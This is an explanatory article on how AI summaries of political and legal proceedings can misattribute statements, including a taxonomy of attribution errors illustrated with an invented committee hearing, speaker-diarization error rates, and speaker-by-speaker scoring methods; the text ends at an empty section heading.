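# Attribution faithfulness in AI summaries of political and legal proceedings

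## What faithful attribution means and how a summary can fail at it

Attribution faithfulness is the degree to which a summary credits people with what the record shows they said and nothing else. It applies to any summary of what people said, but it matters most for proceedings, which are recorded deliberations with opposing sides, such as a committee hearing, a parliamentary debate, a deposition (the questioning of a witness under oath before a trial) or a trial. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write such summaries, and anyone who reads one instead of the transcript relies on it to know who said what.

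In political and legal proceedings, much of what anyone says is a claim that someone else in the room rejects. A minister defends a policy that the opposition attacks, and a prosecutor asserts what the defence denies. A summary of a scientific article can drop "the authors argue" and lose little, because the article usually has one voice, but a summary of a hearing that leaves out who made an allegation presents it as a finding. Readers can also check a summary of a proceeding line by line against the official record, which is the authorised transcript or report (Hansard, in Britain and Canada).

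### Where legislatures use AI summaries

Summarising a proceeding usually starts with a transcript. Several committees of the German Bundestag use a tool named Whisper to transcribe meetings soon after they end. Albin (2026) counts about 250 users and 2,344 hours of transcribed meetings as of 2025. The tool recently gained speaker recognition, and replacement lists fix errors in technical terms and personal names afterwards. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, describes the next step in a model use case. A documentalist picks the transcript of a chamber or committee session, an AI service drafts a summary report, and the documentalist corrects and finalises it. The finished report should make clear who spoke in each intervention.

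Governments also want AI tools for following parliamentary proceedings. Canada's ParlBrief transcribes committee meetings with Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recognition model. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, cites a government memo on how much time public servants spend summarizing hearings when Parliament is busy. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says ministers' offices use a search tool called Parlex to prepare for debates, and policy teams use it to find quotations from parliamentarians for their own communications. A department could then publish a misattributed quotation under its own name.

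The practice is more scattered in the US Congress. Representative Keith Self's office built a tool that summarises introduced bills and recommends floor strategies, and each run costs less than a dollar, according to the prepared text in the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. FedScoop reported in *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026) that one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries went to the House Rules Committee with "Claude responded" still in it.

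Chairman Bryan Steil opened the hearing with those remarks on 25 June 2026. The website Citizen Portal published at least four articles about the hearing, each with a notice that AI had produced the text and that AI makes mistakes. Readers can partly check these articles against the Committee on House Administration's own page of excerpts, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, which lists a single witness, Karen Donfried, the director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

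Much of the substance in three Citizen Portal articles is accurate. *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI; CRS official highlights data tools* (2026) matches the committee's excerpts on Donfried's advice to "go to CRS first" and her doubts about AI-written analysis, though it refers to her as "he" and to Representative Laurel Lee as "J. Lee". *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) quotes a question from Representative Stephanie Bice word for word but calls the full committee a subcommittee and Donfried "a CRS representative". The headline of *Chair urges CRS to balance bold AI innovation with impartial, trusted analysis* (2026) turns a question into an exhortation, which is defensible given the general direction of Steil's remarks. In his prepared text, he asked how the service could innovate boldly and still serve every member impartially.

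Citizen Portal's article on Representative Morgan Griffith, *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias, cites Washington Post study* (2026), is worse. Its headline refers to "witnesses" in the plural. In the text, Griffith mentions a "Dr. Don Fritz" who urged caution, and an unnamed witness then agrees that scepticism is in order. "Don Fritz" is almost certainly Donfried, mistranscribed, so readers are led to think that two experts agreed, when the committee heard only one. A replacement list like the Bundestag's, with the witness's name on it, would probably have prevented the error.

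### The Congressional Research Service test

Donfried brought a test result to the hearing. CRS is the nonpartisan research arm of Congress, and its analysts write summaries of bills. They have long been behind on this work. At an earlier hearing covered by FedScoop, Robert Newlen, then the service's interim director, described a "huge backlog" and a plan to develop five models to help. By March 2026, Newlen was Acting Librarian of Congress, in charge of the library that includes CRS. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) told House appropriators that bill summaries were still the top priority among the Library's AI experiments.

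Over two years the service tested six models on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's account of Donfried's testimony. Legis1, a congressional news and data platform, reports 3,000 AI-generated summaries. The two figures are consistent if the models produced about three summaries per bill, but neither account explains how they relate.

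In the excerpts that the Committee on House Administration published, Donfried told Bice that AI perhaps could not produce a bill summary "out of the gate", so CRS had since broken the job into steps. The first was to be a tool that tells analysts which bills are heading to the floor. A model trained on legislative data would have to wait for funding.

The test did not measure attribution, and could hardly have done so, because a bill has no speakers. The pass mark combined the test's four criteria, so a summary that was accurate but incoherent failed along with one that got the law wrong. Neither press account breaks the failures down or names the models. Since the testing ran for two years, some of the results probably come from models that are now well out of date. So the figure is good evidence that a demanding professional editor would have rejected nearly all of those drafts, but it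 doesn't show how often a model confuses one committee member with another. According to Legis1, CRS plans a twelve-month comparison of five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot) in fiscal 2027.

### Faithful to the record, or true

Suppose a witness testifies that a bridge is safe, and a month later it collapses. "The witness said the bridge was safe" is still faithful. Now suppose the witness says the last inspection was in 2019, when it was actually in 2018, and the model writes that the witness said 2018. That sentence is unfaithful even though the year is correct, and it hides the witness's mistake from the reader.

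The most detailed published list of such failures comes from news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, issued the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside a study in which 22 public media organisations evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The toolkit defines accuracy to include both known truth and fidelity to a cited source, but it lists failures of each separately. "Fabricated facts" are false statements that come from no cited source. "Lack of fidelity to sources" covers answers that misrepresent a source, whether or not they are true. In one example, ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation".

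For a proceeding, the record is the better standard. The sides dispute the facts, and a summary that settles the dispute favours one of them. In one of the toolkit's examples, Copilot gave the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, and the evaluator from Radio-Canada objected that several economists had refuted it. Adding "the White House says" would have made the sentence both faithful and true, without anyone having to judge the economics.

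A summary can attribute a false claim faithfully, and a hurried reader may remember the claim but forget who made it. The summariser can legitimately correct the claim if the reader can see that the correction doesn't come from anyone in the proceedings. The toolkit has a separate category, "editorialization", for an assistant's own opinions when they aren't marked as such. Official texts can also differ from what was said. Steil's opening statement was published "as prepared for delivery", and speakers depart from prepared texts.

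### An invented hearing

The errors are easiest to tell apart when they are illustrated with the same text. The people, parties and facts in the following exchange are invented.

A committee is considering a bill that would require speed limiters on every bus in the state. Ms Bram of the Coast Party sponsors it, Mr Teale of the Plains Party opposes it, and the witness is Dr Orsak, who runs the state's road safety office.

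> Ms Bram begins, "This bill will save lives. Limiters cut deaths by half on the northern routes, so why did your office wait four years to try them?" Dr Orsak replies that there was no money for a trial until last year. "Crashes fell in the trial, but I would not put a number on it yet. I support limiters on long-distance buses. I oppose them on city buses, and the bill requires both." Mr Teale asks whether drivers have complained. "The drivers' union told us that some of its members find the limiters dangerous when overtaking," says Dr Orsak. "We found no crash that supports that." Mr Teale ends by saying, "I speak only for myself, since some in my party will vote for this bill. It is a gift to the company that makes the devices."

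Misattribution means crediting a statement to someone who did not make it, as in "Dr Orsak called the bill a gift to the company that makes the devices" when another speaker at the hearing said this. A checker who asks only whether the claim appears in the transcript will miss the error. The toolkit's example is a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, that a minerals deal was "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed it to President Zelensky, although the source it cited named Svyrydenko. Svyrydenko and Zelensky served in the same government, but in a hearing the same error can attribute a remark to the opposing side.

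If the summary instead reads "The bill is a gift to the company that makes the devices", without naming a speaker, the error is attribution loss, the presentation of one person's opinion or allegation as fact. For example, the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra praised NATO in an interview, and Copilot presented his praise as a plain description of the alliance. In a milder form, the summary shows that the statements are claims but leaves unclear who made them. When asked why Ukraine could not join NATO, Perplexity mixed together the opposing positions of the two sides of the war.

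A summary of Dr Orsak's evidence could easily contain a stance reversal, which names the right speaker but reports the opposite of their position. An example is "Dr Orsak supported limiters on city buses". She opposed them, but the sentence has the right topic and takes nearly all its words from her answer. The mistake is easy to make because she supported one half of the bill and opposed the other in consecutive sentences. "Dr Orsak supports the bill" is also wrong, though less obviously, because she never gave a view on the bill as a whole.

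Omission means leaving out a speaker or a position. A summary might report only that Dr Orsak backs limiters on long-distance buses. Every word would be faithful, but a reader would still think that the state's safety chief is on Ms Bram's side. All summaries leave things out, so the term needs a threshold. Under the toolkit's sensible threshold, a missing viewpoint counts as an omission when its absence makes the answer misleading or partial. In the toolkit's example, which is close to a proceeding, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

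Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's exact words. A summary that quotes Dr Orsak as saying "crashes fell sharply" has altered a quotation, while one that quotes her as saying "this bill goes too far" has invented one. The toolkit makes the same distinction. An alteration may arise innocently. Justin Trudeau said of the tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several media outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT then attributed "stupid trade war" to him as a verbatim quotation. Invention is harder to excuse. When asked about a strike of refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity made up one quotation for the union and another for the city council.

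A summary can also report a questioner's premise as the witness's testimony, an error more typical of proceedings than of news because it requires a questioner. Ms Bram claimed that limiters cut deaths by half while asking about the delay. Dr Orsak answered the question about the delay and then declined to give any number, so "Dr Orsak testified that limiters had cut deaths by half" attributes Ms Bram's claim to the wrong person. If Dr Orsak had replied "yes, by half", the claim would have been hers as well. Silence on a premise is not assent, and lawyers and legislators put premises in their questions knowing that a witness will not stop to contest every clause. The real hearing on CRS contains a harmless example. In the published excerpts, Bice says that the service tested six models without success, and Donfried answers without repeating the statement. A summary written from those excerpts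 alone should credit the statement to Bice, although she was restating what Donfried had said at the start.

Bice's remark is therefore nested speech, one person's report of what another person said. The invented hearing has a longer chain, in which some drivers told the union, the union told the safety office, and Dr Orsak told the committee. "Dr Orsak said that limiters are dangerous when overtaking" attributes the drivers' complaint to Dr Orsak, who had found no crash to support it. Journalists are regularly credited in this way with claims they only reported. Copilot, for example, credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Models can also attribute nested speech correctly. Citizen Portal's article on Griffith, despite its trouble with names, makes clear that his percentages on chatbot bias were his own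 summary of tests by the Washington Post.

Finally, a summary can attribute one member's view to a whole party: "The Plains Party called the bill a gift to the manufacturer." Mr Teale had said explicitly that he spoke for himself and that some of his colleagues would vote the other way. Members rarely make this so clear. Usually the record shows only that one member said something, and writing "Republicans argued" or "Labour said" requires evidence that others in the party said it too, or that the member was speaking for them.

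The toolkit has no separate categories for premises, nested speech or over-extension to a party. All three would fall under its broad heading for misleading attribution of opinion. That is reasonable for answers to news questions but too coarse for a hearing, where much of the talk is questions and reports of what others said. The toolkit's categories also overlap by design, as do the ones here. For example, the sentence about deaths cut by half is both a misattribution and a premise mistaken for testimony. An auditor who records both labels should still count one error.

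### How much an error matters

Calling Dr Orsak "Mr Orsak" is an error, and so is reporting that she wants limiters on city buses. Simply counting errors gives the two equal weight, even though they differ in what they would lead a reader to believe.

How serious an error is depends partly on who the speaker is. If a summary attributes Mr Teale's line about a gift to Dr Orsak, a politician's jibe gains the authority of an official whom the committee called as an expert. Severity also depends on whether a reader could notice the error. An attentive reader may find an opinion with no speaker odd, but a reversed stance reads as smoothly as the correct one and can be detected only by checking the record. Errors in quotation marks are more serious still. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* points out that a verbatim quotation can carry legal liability and leads readers to expect far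 more exactness than a paraphrase does. Four levels of severity are enough for most purposes.

| Level | Effect on the reader | Example from the invented hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, slight | Has a detail about the speaker wrong, but can still find the right person and position | "Mr Orsak" for Dr Orsak |
| 2, moderate | Misses or misplaces a position on a side issue | No mention of the drivers' complaint |
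| 3, serious | Has a wrong idea of who stands where on the matter under decision | The "gift" remark credited to the whole Plains Party |
| 4, grave | Believes that a named person took the opposite position, or spoke words that person never spoke, on the matter under decision | Dr Orsak "supported limiters on city buses" |

Each error is rated individually, so errors of the same type can have different levels. Leaving out the drivers' complaint is moderate. Leaving out Dr Orsak's objection to limiters on city buses is serious, because the committee has to decide exactly that. Presenting the premise about deaths as her testimony is grave, because she had just refused to supply a figure. The headline figure of the BBC and EBU study counts answers with a "significant issue", which is one that could materially mislead the user. Errors at levels 3 and 4 would meet that threshold, and so would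 some at level 2.

Grading errors by severity takes judgement, which a grader's politics can affect. Someone who favours the bill may well consider an error against it more serious than the matching error in its favour. Publishing the ungraded counts next to the graded ones helps readers see how much of a result depends on the grading.

### Precision and recall in plain words

The unit for counting is the attributed claim, which is one statement that a summary credits to a named person or side. A four-sentence summary of the invented hearing might read: "Ms Bram said the bill would save lives. Dr Orsak said limiters had cut deaths by half on the northern routes. Dr Orsak supported limiters on long-distance buses. Mr Teale called the bill a gift to the company that makes the devices."

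Attribution precision is the share of a summary's attributed claims that the named speaker's own words support. Of the four claims here, only the one about deaths fails, so precision is 75%. Readers of a summary can use its precision to judge how far to trust it.

Attribution recall is the share of the speakers' main positions in the record that the summary reports and credits correctly. Someone has to list those positions first, and people can reasonably disagree about the list. Say there are five: Ms Bram's belief that the bill will save lives, Dr Orsak's support for limiters on long-distance buses, her opposition to them on city buses, her refusal to put a number on the trial, and Mr Teale's charge about the manufacturer. The summary has three of them, so recall is 60%. The two missing positions are both Dr Orsak's, and Ms Bram would have found them unwelcome.

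Neither precision nor recall alone is enough to judge a summary. A summary that correctly reported one of the five positions and nothing else would have 100% precision but 20% recall. One that correctly reported all five but added five false claims would have 100% recall but 50% precision.

Precision and recall together still miss lost attributions. Without the words "Dr Orsak said", the second sentence would read "Limiters had cut deaths by half on the northern routes." It would no longer count as an attributed claim, so precision would rise from 75% to 100% while recall stayed at 60%. But readers would see the sponsor's contested figure stated as fact, without even a name to check. A scorer therefore has to count attribution loss separately, or a system could improve its score by naming fewer speakers.

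## Getting the right speaker into the transcript

A summary can repeat a wrong name from the transcript without adding any mistakes of its own. Suppose the transcript of the invented hearing puts Dr Orsak's name on Mr Teale's line about a gift to the manufacturer. A summary that attributes the line to her has perfect attribution precision against that transcript. A checker can find the error only by consulting the recording or an independent official record.

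### From audio to names

Automatic systems commonly build a labelled transcript in three steps. Speech recognition turns the audio into words with timestamps. Diarization divides the recording into stretches by speaker and gives each voice an arbitrary label such as "SPEAKER_06". A person or a model then matches the labels to names. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) ran all three steps on more than 25,000 city council meetings in California. They used Whisper for the words, the open-source program pyannote for the voices, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to infer names from the text, since members of the public normally introduce themselves and a clerk may announce the next speaker.

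Speech recognition harms attribution mainly by getting names and small words wrong. A recognition error probably turned "Donfried" into "Don Fritz", and a missing "not" can reverse a witness's position. Crosstalk makes such errors more likely.

Diarization can merge two people under one label or split one person across two. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, tested pyannote on US council meetings by asking three assistants whether pairs of clips had the same voice. In four cities, a majority of the assistants heard two people in 12.2% of pairs that shared a label, and one person in 7.3% of pairs with different labels. The main cause of these errors was people talking over each other.

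Merging speakers' turns is particularly harmful in a hearing, where people who interrupt each other are often on opposite sides. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan et al., 2026) gives an example from a recorded meeting. One person offered to explain something, a second said "yeah", a third asked whether the first had annotated her code nicely, and the first replied "oh yeah". The software merged all four turns and attributed them to the second person, who had said only "yeah". In a hearing, the same error would attribute a questioner's premise to the witness as testimony.

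Accuracy varies widely from meeting to meeting. The usual measure, diarization error rate, is the amount of speech that the software misses, detects where there is none, or assigns to the wrong speaker, divided by total speaking time. Across seven council meetings, Liu and colleagues found rates from 0.4% to 21.7%, with 7.6% overall. The two highest rates were in Brockton, Massachusetts, where many recordings are of noisy committee sessions. The true rates are probably a little higher, because the annotators corrected pyannote's draft instead of starting from scratch.

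A chair who speaks often can make these figures look better than they are. Officials took up about 83% of the speaking time in the hand-labelled recordings, so software that recognises a few familiar voices gets most of the minutes right. Another measure, the Jaccard error rate, gives every speaker equal weight. One Jersey City meeting had a diarization error rate of 4.6% but a Jaccard error rate of 28.0%, which suggests that the errors fell mostly on people who said little. A witness who answers only three questions faces the same risk. Chairs also tend to say a witness's name just before the witness begins, so if the software marks the change of speaker slightly late, it can attribute the opening words of the testimony to the chair.

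Remote witnesses sound different from people in the room, and their sound can change during a session. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes a recording in which a change of surroundings led the diarization software to give one person two labels. A language model merged the labels by following the conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) instead takes the speaker's name from the highlighted tile in Zoom recordings. But the tile shows the account name, which may be the name of the witness's lawyer, and several officials may be sharing one camera.

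The last step, naming, is also unreliable. Martin and Venugopal compared Gemini's names for 1,300 speakers with those that research assistants inferred from the transcripts. Both gave a name for 960 speakers, and the surnames matched exactly for 74% of them. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as a spelling variant or a missing first name. But for 125 speakers the two names were completely different, and in 86% of those cases Gemini's name appeared elsewhere in the transcript. So Gemini may have given about one in nine of the 960 speakers someone else's name. The assistants may have made some of these mistakes, since they had only the text to go on. A clerk with a list of attendees can catch an invented name, but not a real attendee's name on the wrong speech.

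Language models can also revise the speaker labels afterwards. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method, DiarizationLM, which gives a model the transcript and its labels together. This is riskier for a hearing than for an office meeting, because a model that relies on what each person would plausibly say may reassign a dissenting remark to someone on the other side. Wording is weak evidence of party. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset from 16,130 congressional committee hearings, includes an attempt to predict the questioner's party that was right 59% of the time, only 8% above the rate for always guessing the larger party. A current language model might do better, but it would still tend to fail on members who break with their party.

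### Counting wrong words and wrong speakers

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. It ignores who said each word. The speaker-aware version is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. To calculate it, a program joins all the words under each speaker label, then pairs the labels one-to-one with real speakers in the way that gives the fewest word errors.

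Suppose Ms Bram says "I support it", Mr Teale says "I oppose it", and the transcript swaps their names, reversing their positions. All six words are right, so the word error rate is 0. cpWER is also 0, because the program is allowed to pair the label "Bram" with Mr Teale and the label "Teale" with Ms Bram, and then everything matches. Comparing the words under each name gives one wrong word for each member, or 2/6 = 33%.

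If the software puts all six words under one label instead, cpWER is 100%. The member given that label has three inserted words, and the other has three deleted words. Researchers designed cpWER for anonymous labels, where it doesn't matter who is "Speaker 1". It exposes merges and splits well, but checking whether the names are right requires a name-by-name comparison.

Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, use a stricter version, speaker-identified cpWER (SI-cpWER), which allows only one pairing of labels and people for a whole collection of meetings. If the two members repeat their six words at the next meeting, and this time the transcript has the right names, cpWER is 0 for both meetings, but SI-cpWER counts 2 errors in 12 words, or 17%. If the transcripts swapped the names at every meeting, even SI-cpWER would be 0.

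The study covers eight systems and three sets of recordings, each from a single audio channel. One set has 129 office meetings with 12 speakers in all, another has the same meetings with added noise, and the last has two long dinner parties. The error rates below are averages over the three sets.

| System | cpWER | SI-cpWER | Identities created for the 12 office speakers, without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
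| ThyVoice | 46.9% | 47.1% | 14 |
| ElevenLabs | 40.5% | 54.8% | 14–16 |
| SE-DiCoW | 41.9% | 55.2% | 24 |
| PyannoteAI | 49.6% | 59.8% | 75 |
| AssemblyAI | 50.8% | 61.3% | 14 |
| WhisperX | 59.2% | 67.3% | 20 |
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 72.5% | 71 |
| Deepgram | 72.7% | 76.0% | 26 |

ElevenLabs had the lowest cpWER but lost its lead on SI-cpWER, which requires each person to keep one identity. On the dinner parties, its error rate rose from 44% to 74%. ThyVoice, the authors' own system, did best overall on SI-cpWER. SE-DiCoW, an academic system, beat ThyVoice on both sets of office meetings, but its training data included recordings from the same collection.

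A hearing room with a microphone at every seat should be easier than any of these settings, so error rates there would probably be lower. The systems' weakness at keeping track of people matters more, because a committee has much the same members every week. One cause is contamination of voiceprints, the stored voice profiles that a system uses to recognise people. In a test of ThyVoice on 20 meetings, SI-cpWER was 41% when the voiceprints came only from single-speaker stretches and 68% when they included overlapping speech, while the ordinary cpWER hardly changed.

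### What a summariser does with a faulty transcript

CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 were competitions in transcribing conversations from distant microphones. In their review *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise the competitors' transcripts of office meetings in about 200 words each, prompting it to make clear who said what. GPT-4o then scored the summaries against the correct transcripts. The competitors' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70% on a version of cpWER that also checks timing, yet most of the differences between their summary scores were within one standard error.

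The reviewers also damaged correct transcripts on purpose. Deleting half the words lowered the summary scores appreciably. Giving every utterance a random speaker while keeping the words apparently did not, although it pushed the error rate to 114%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a misattributed word counts twice, as a deletion for one speaker and an insertion for another.)

Cornell and colleagues conclude that language models are remarkably good at recovering from transcription errors. That is believable for garbled words but not for random speaker labels, because almost nothing then connects "speaker 3" with a particular person. Gemini could hardly have restored the right numbers. It more likely passed the errors on or wrote summaries that named fewer speakers, and the judge model did not penalise those summaries much. The reviewers did not count wrong speakers separately. They also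 matched each system's labels to the correct ones before summarising, which would have undone a complete swap of two speakers' labels. It is therefore still unclear how often a summarising model corrects a wrong name, and a good overall score for a summary is poor evidence that its names are right.

There is clearer evidence on how wrongly transcribed words affect summaries. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, used transcripts that included parliamentary committee meetings. They converted the text to synthetic speech, added noise and echo, transcribed it again with Whisper, and had four language models summarise the results. The summaries became significantly worse at a word error rate of roughly 20%. For three of the four models, correcting named entities (such as people, places and organisations)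 gave the most improvement for the effort. The models were small ones from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment did not include speaker errors, but the results support spending a clerk's limited time on names first.

### Official records

Official records usually name speakers reliably, because reporters know the members and editors check the text. German parliamentary records have a regular enough format that *SpeakGer* (2024) could split session documents into speeches by searching for fixed text patterns. Interjections are harder to attribute, and the dataset lists some of their speakers as "unknown".

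An official record may be less exact about words than about names. Hansard leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious slips. Members of the US Congress can revise their remarks for the Congressional Record and insert speeches they never delivered. A summary may therefore quote the record faithfully and still differ from the audio. Court transcripts follow stricter rules. Automatic transcripts may preserve a hesitation or slip that an editor would remove, but nobody has confirmed the names. When a quotation is disputed, it is best to check the words against the recording and the speaker against the official record.

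Official records can also help settle disagreements between people and models. For a council vote in Santa Barbara, Martin and Venugopal found that their research assistant had recorded four votes in favour and three abstentions, while Gemini had recorded four in favour and three against. The official minutes matched Gemini's count. But the official record often appears only after people want the summary, so someone has to check the automatic labels in the meantime.

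### Checking the labels before summarising

Human corrections work best when the software also learns from them. In a test by He and colleagues on 16 recorded meetings, the software initially put 22.05% of speaking time under the wrong name. Automatically splitting stretches that seemed to contain several voices reduced this error to 17.33%. Correcting individual passages brought no further gain by itself (17.67%), but the error fell to 10.43% when the system also used the corrected passages as new voice samples. GPT-4o stood in for the users, and in a check on other meetings only 79% of its corrections were accurate, so a clerk who knows the members might do better.

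For a hearing, a clerk could use the following procedure.

1. Before the hearing, list everyone who may speak, with the correct spellings and roles. Add the names to the speech recogniser's replacement list, and let the naming software choose only from the list or "unidentified".
2. Save any evidence of who had the floor, such as microphone logs, separate audio channels and the video call's participant list. Ask each remote witness who else is at the camera.
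3. After diarization, compare the number of labels with the number of people who spoke. Too many labels means that the software has split someone, and too few means that it has merged people. A matching total can still hide one error of each kind.
4. For each label, play a clip from the person's first, middle and last turns. Check that the voice is the same in all three and belongs to the person named. The median council meeting in the corpus of Liu and colleagues had 16 speakers, which would mean 48 short clips.
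5. Listen in full to votes, interruptions, one-word answers and the moments when the chair hands over to a witness. Do the same for any passage that the summary is likely to quote.
6. Correct the labels and give the software new voice samples from the corrected passages, using only those with a single speaker. Then run the diarization again and check any label that changes.
7. Mark a passage as "unidentified speaker" if doubt remains, and instruct the summarising model to keep that wording instead of guessing.
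8. When the official record comes out, compare its names with those in the summary and publish a correction if they differ.

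## Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

Once the transcript has the right names, a checker can score the summary. The easiest way is to have software measure how closely it resembles the source. ROUGE, the older of two common measures, counts the word sequences that both texts share, so rewording lowers the score. Rewording has less effect on BERTScore, which represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context, and pairs it with the most similar word in the other text. Neither measure accounts for who said what.

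### The doughnut debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with a three-sentence debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this debate, first as a whole and then speaker by speaker.

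| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole summary | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions exchanged | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When scored as a whole, the summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions gets a BERTScore of 0.72, while a faithful paraphrase gets only 0.62. The swapped summary scores higher because it keeps almost all of the original summary's wording, most of which the paraphrase replaces. A developer who chose systems by this score would favour those that copy wording, whether or not they get the names right.

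Scoring each speaker separately puts the paraphrase (0.56) only slightly above the exchange (0.50) and the omission (0.51). The paraphrase still scores far below the faithful summary.

Whole-summary scores are just as uninformative on real debates. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, had two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, summarise a European Parliament debate on globalisation. Both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84. The researchers also gave each provision a strength from 0 to 1 based on the arguments for and against it, where 0.5 means evenly contested. A provision on better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. These strengths are rough because the language model that sorted the arguments was only 68% accurate. But it found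 six statements against the provision in Sonnet's summary and one in Haiku's, a difference that the BERTScores did not reflect.

### Rebuilding each speaker from the summary

Cunningham, Cross and Greene score speakers separately by working backwards from the summary. Here D is the summary and i₁ to iₙ are the speeches in the debate.

1. For each speech, give a language model the summary and the speaker's name, but not the speech itself.
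2. Have the model write out the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary credits to that person. This reconstruction is ŝₖ = f(D, speakerₖ), where f stands for the extracting model.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore.
4. Average the results over all n speeches:

> fidelity = (1/n) × Σ BERTScore(iₖ, ŝₖ)

BERTScore combines precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision is high when everything in the reconstruction has a close match in the speech, and recall is high when everything in the speech has a close match in the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues read low precision as a sign that the summary misrepresents the speaker and low recall as a sign that it neglects the speaker.

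In the invented hearing on speed limiters for buses, Mr Teale's main point was his remark about a gift to the manufacturer. If a summary attributes that remark to Dr Orsak, her precision falls because her reconstruction contains something she never said, and his recall falls because his reconstruction lacks his main point.

The method suits plenary debates, in which most members make one speech. A committee witness may answer forty questions, so it is better to join the answers into one text before comparing them with a reconstruction of the whole testimony. Even then, recall will be low for anyone who spoke at length, because no summary can match every sentence of an hour's evidence. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing speakers than as absolute measures.

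The method relies on the extracting model, so the researchers tested that step in two ways. First, they had four models (Mistral 7B, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) produce the reconstructions for seven summaries covering 147 speeches. Correlations between pairs of models' scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, with the highest between Qwen3 and Claude. Second, three expert annotators judged whether Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers were accurate and complete. They put the accuracy at 96% and agreed with one another 93% of the time.

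Those results are good for the extraction, but they don't show that BERTScore, applied afterwards, ranks speakers as a careful reader would. A correlation of 0.74 also allows considerable disagreement about individuals, so an average over hundreds of speeches is more reliable than one member's score in one debate.

The final comparison is the weak point because it still relies on embeddings. Exchanging John's and Paul's opinions lowered the score partly because the two men had used different words. If the summary had instead said that John strongly opposes the proposal to spend more money on doughnuts, his reconstruction would differ from his speech by about one word, and BERTScore would probably rate it highly. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) describes the same problem with "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", and uses a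 language model to compare claims instead.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check that compared the embeddings of two passages to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96, where 1 means identical. The check did worse on altered quantities and on obligations weakened from "must" to "should" than it did on negations. Changes to quantities and obligations both matter in testimony.

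Frias tested embeddings of whole passages, whereas BERTScore works word by word, so his figures do not apply directly to BERTScore. His test sets were also small. Two of the nine embedding set-ups he tried separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well once he had matched the pairs for shared wording. Embeddings can therefore distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase, but anyone relying on them for this should first test them on such pairs.

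### Speakers the summary leaves out

If a summary never mentions a speaker, the reconstruction is empty, and BERTScore software normally returns 0 for both precision and recall. Cunningham, Cross and Greene kept recall at 0 for omitted speakers but set precision to 1. This is reasonable for one speaker, because the summary attributes nothing false to them, but it distorts averages over a group.

A hypothetical debate has ten speakers from the Coast Party and ten from the Plains Party. The summary mentions nine Coast speakers, with an average precision of 0.8, and three Plains speakers, with an average precision of 0.6.

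> Coast Party: (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.82
>
> Plains Party: (3 × 0.6 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.88

The Plains Party now appears to be reported more accurately than the Coast Party, although the summary ignores most of its speakers and does worse on the rest. The software's default rule errs in the other direction by treating every omission as a falsehood, which would give the Coast Party 0.72 and the Plains Party 0.18.

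Publishing two figures for each party is clearer: the share of its speakers whom the summary mentions (90% and 30% here) and the precision for those speakers alone (0.8 and 0.6). The second figure may be based on very few people, so the number of speakers should appear beside it. The rule also explains some of the pattern in the study's own party comparison, where parties with higher recall tend to have lower precision.

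### Checking one claim at a time

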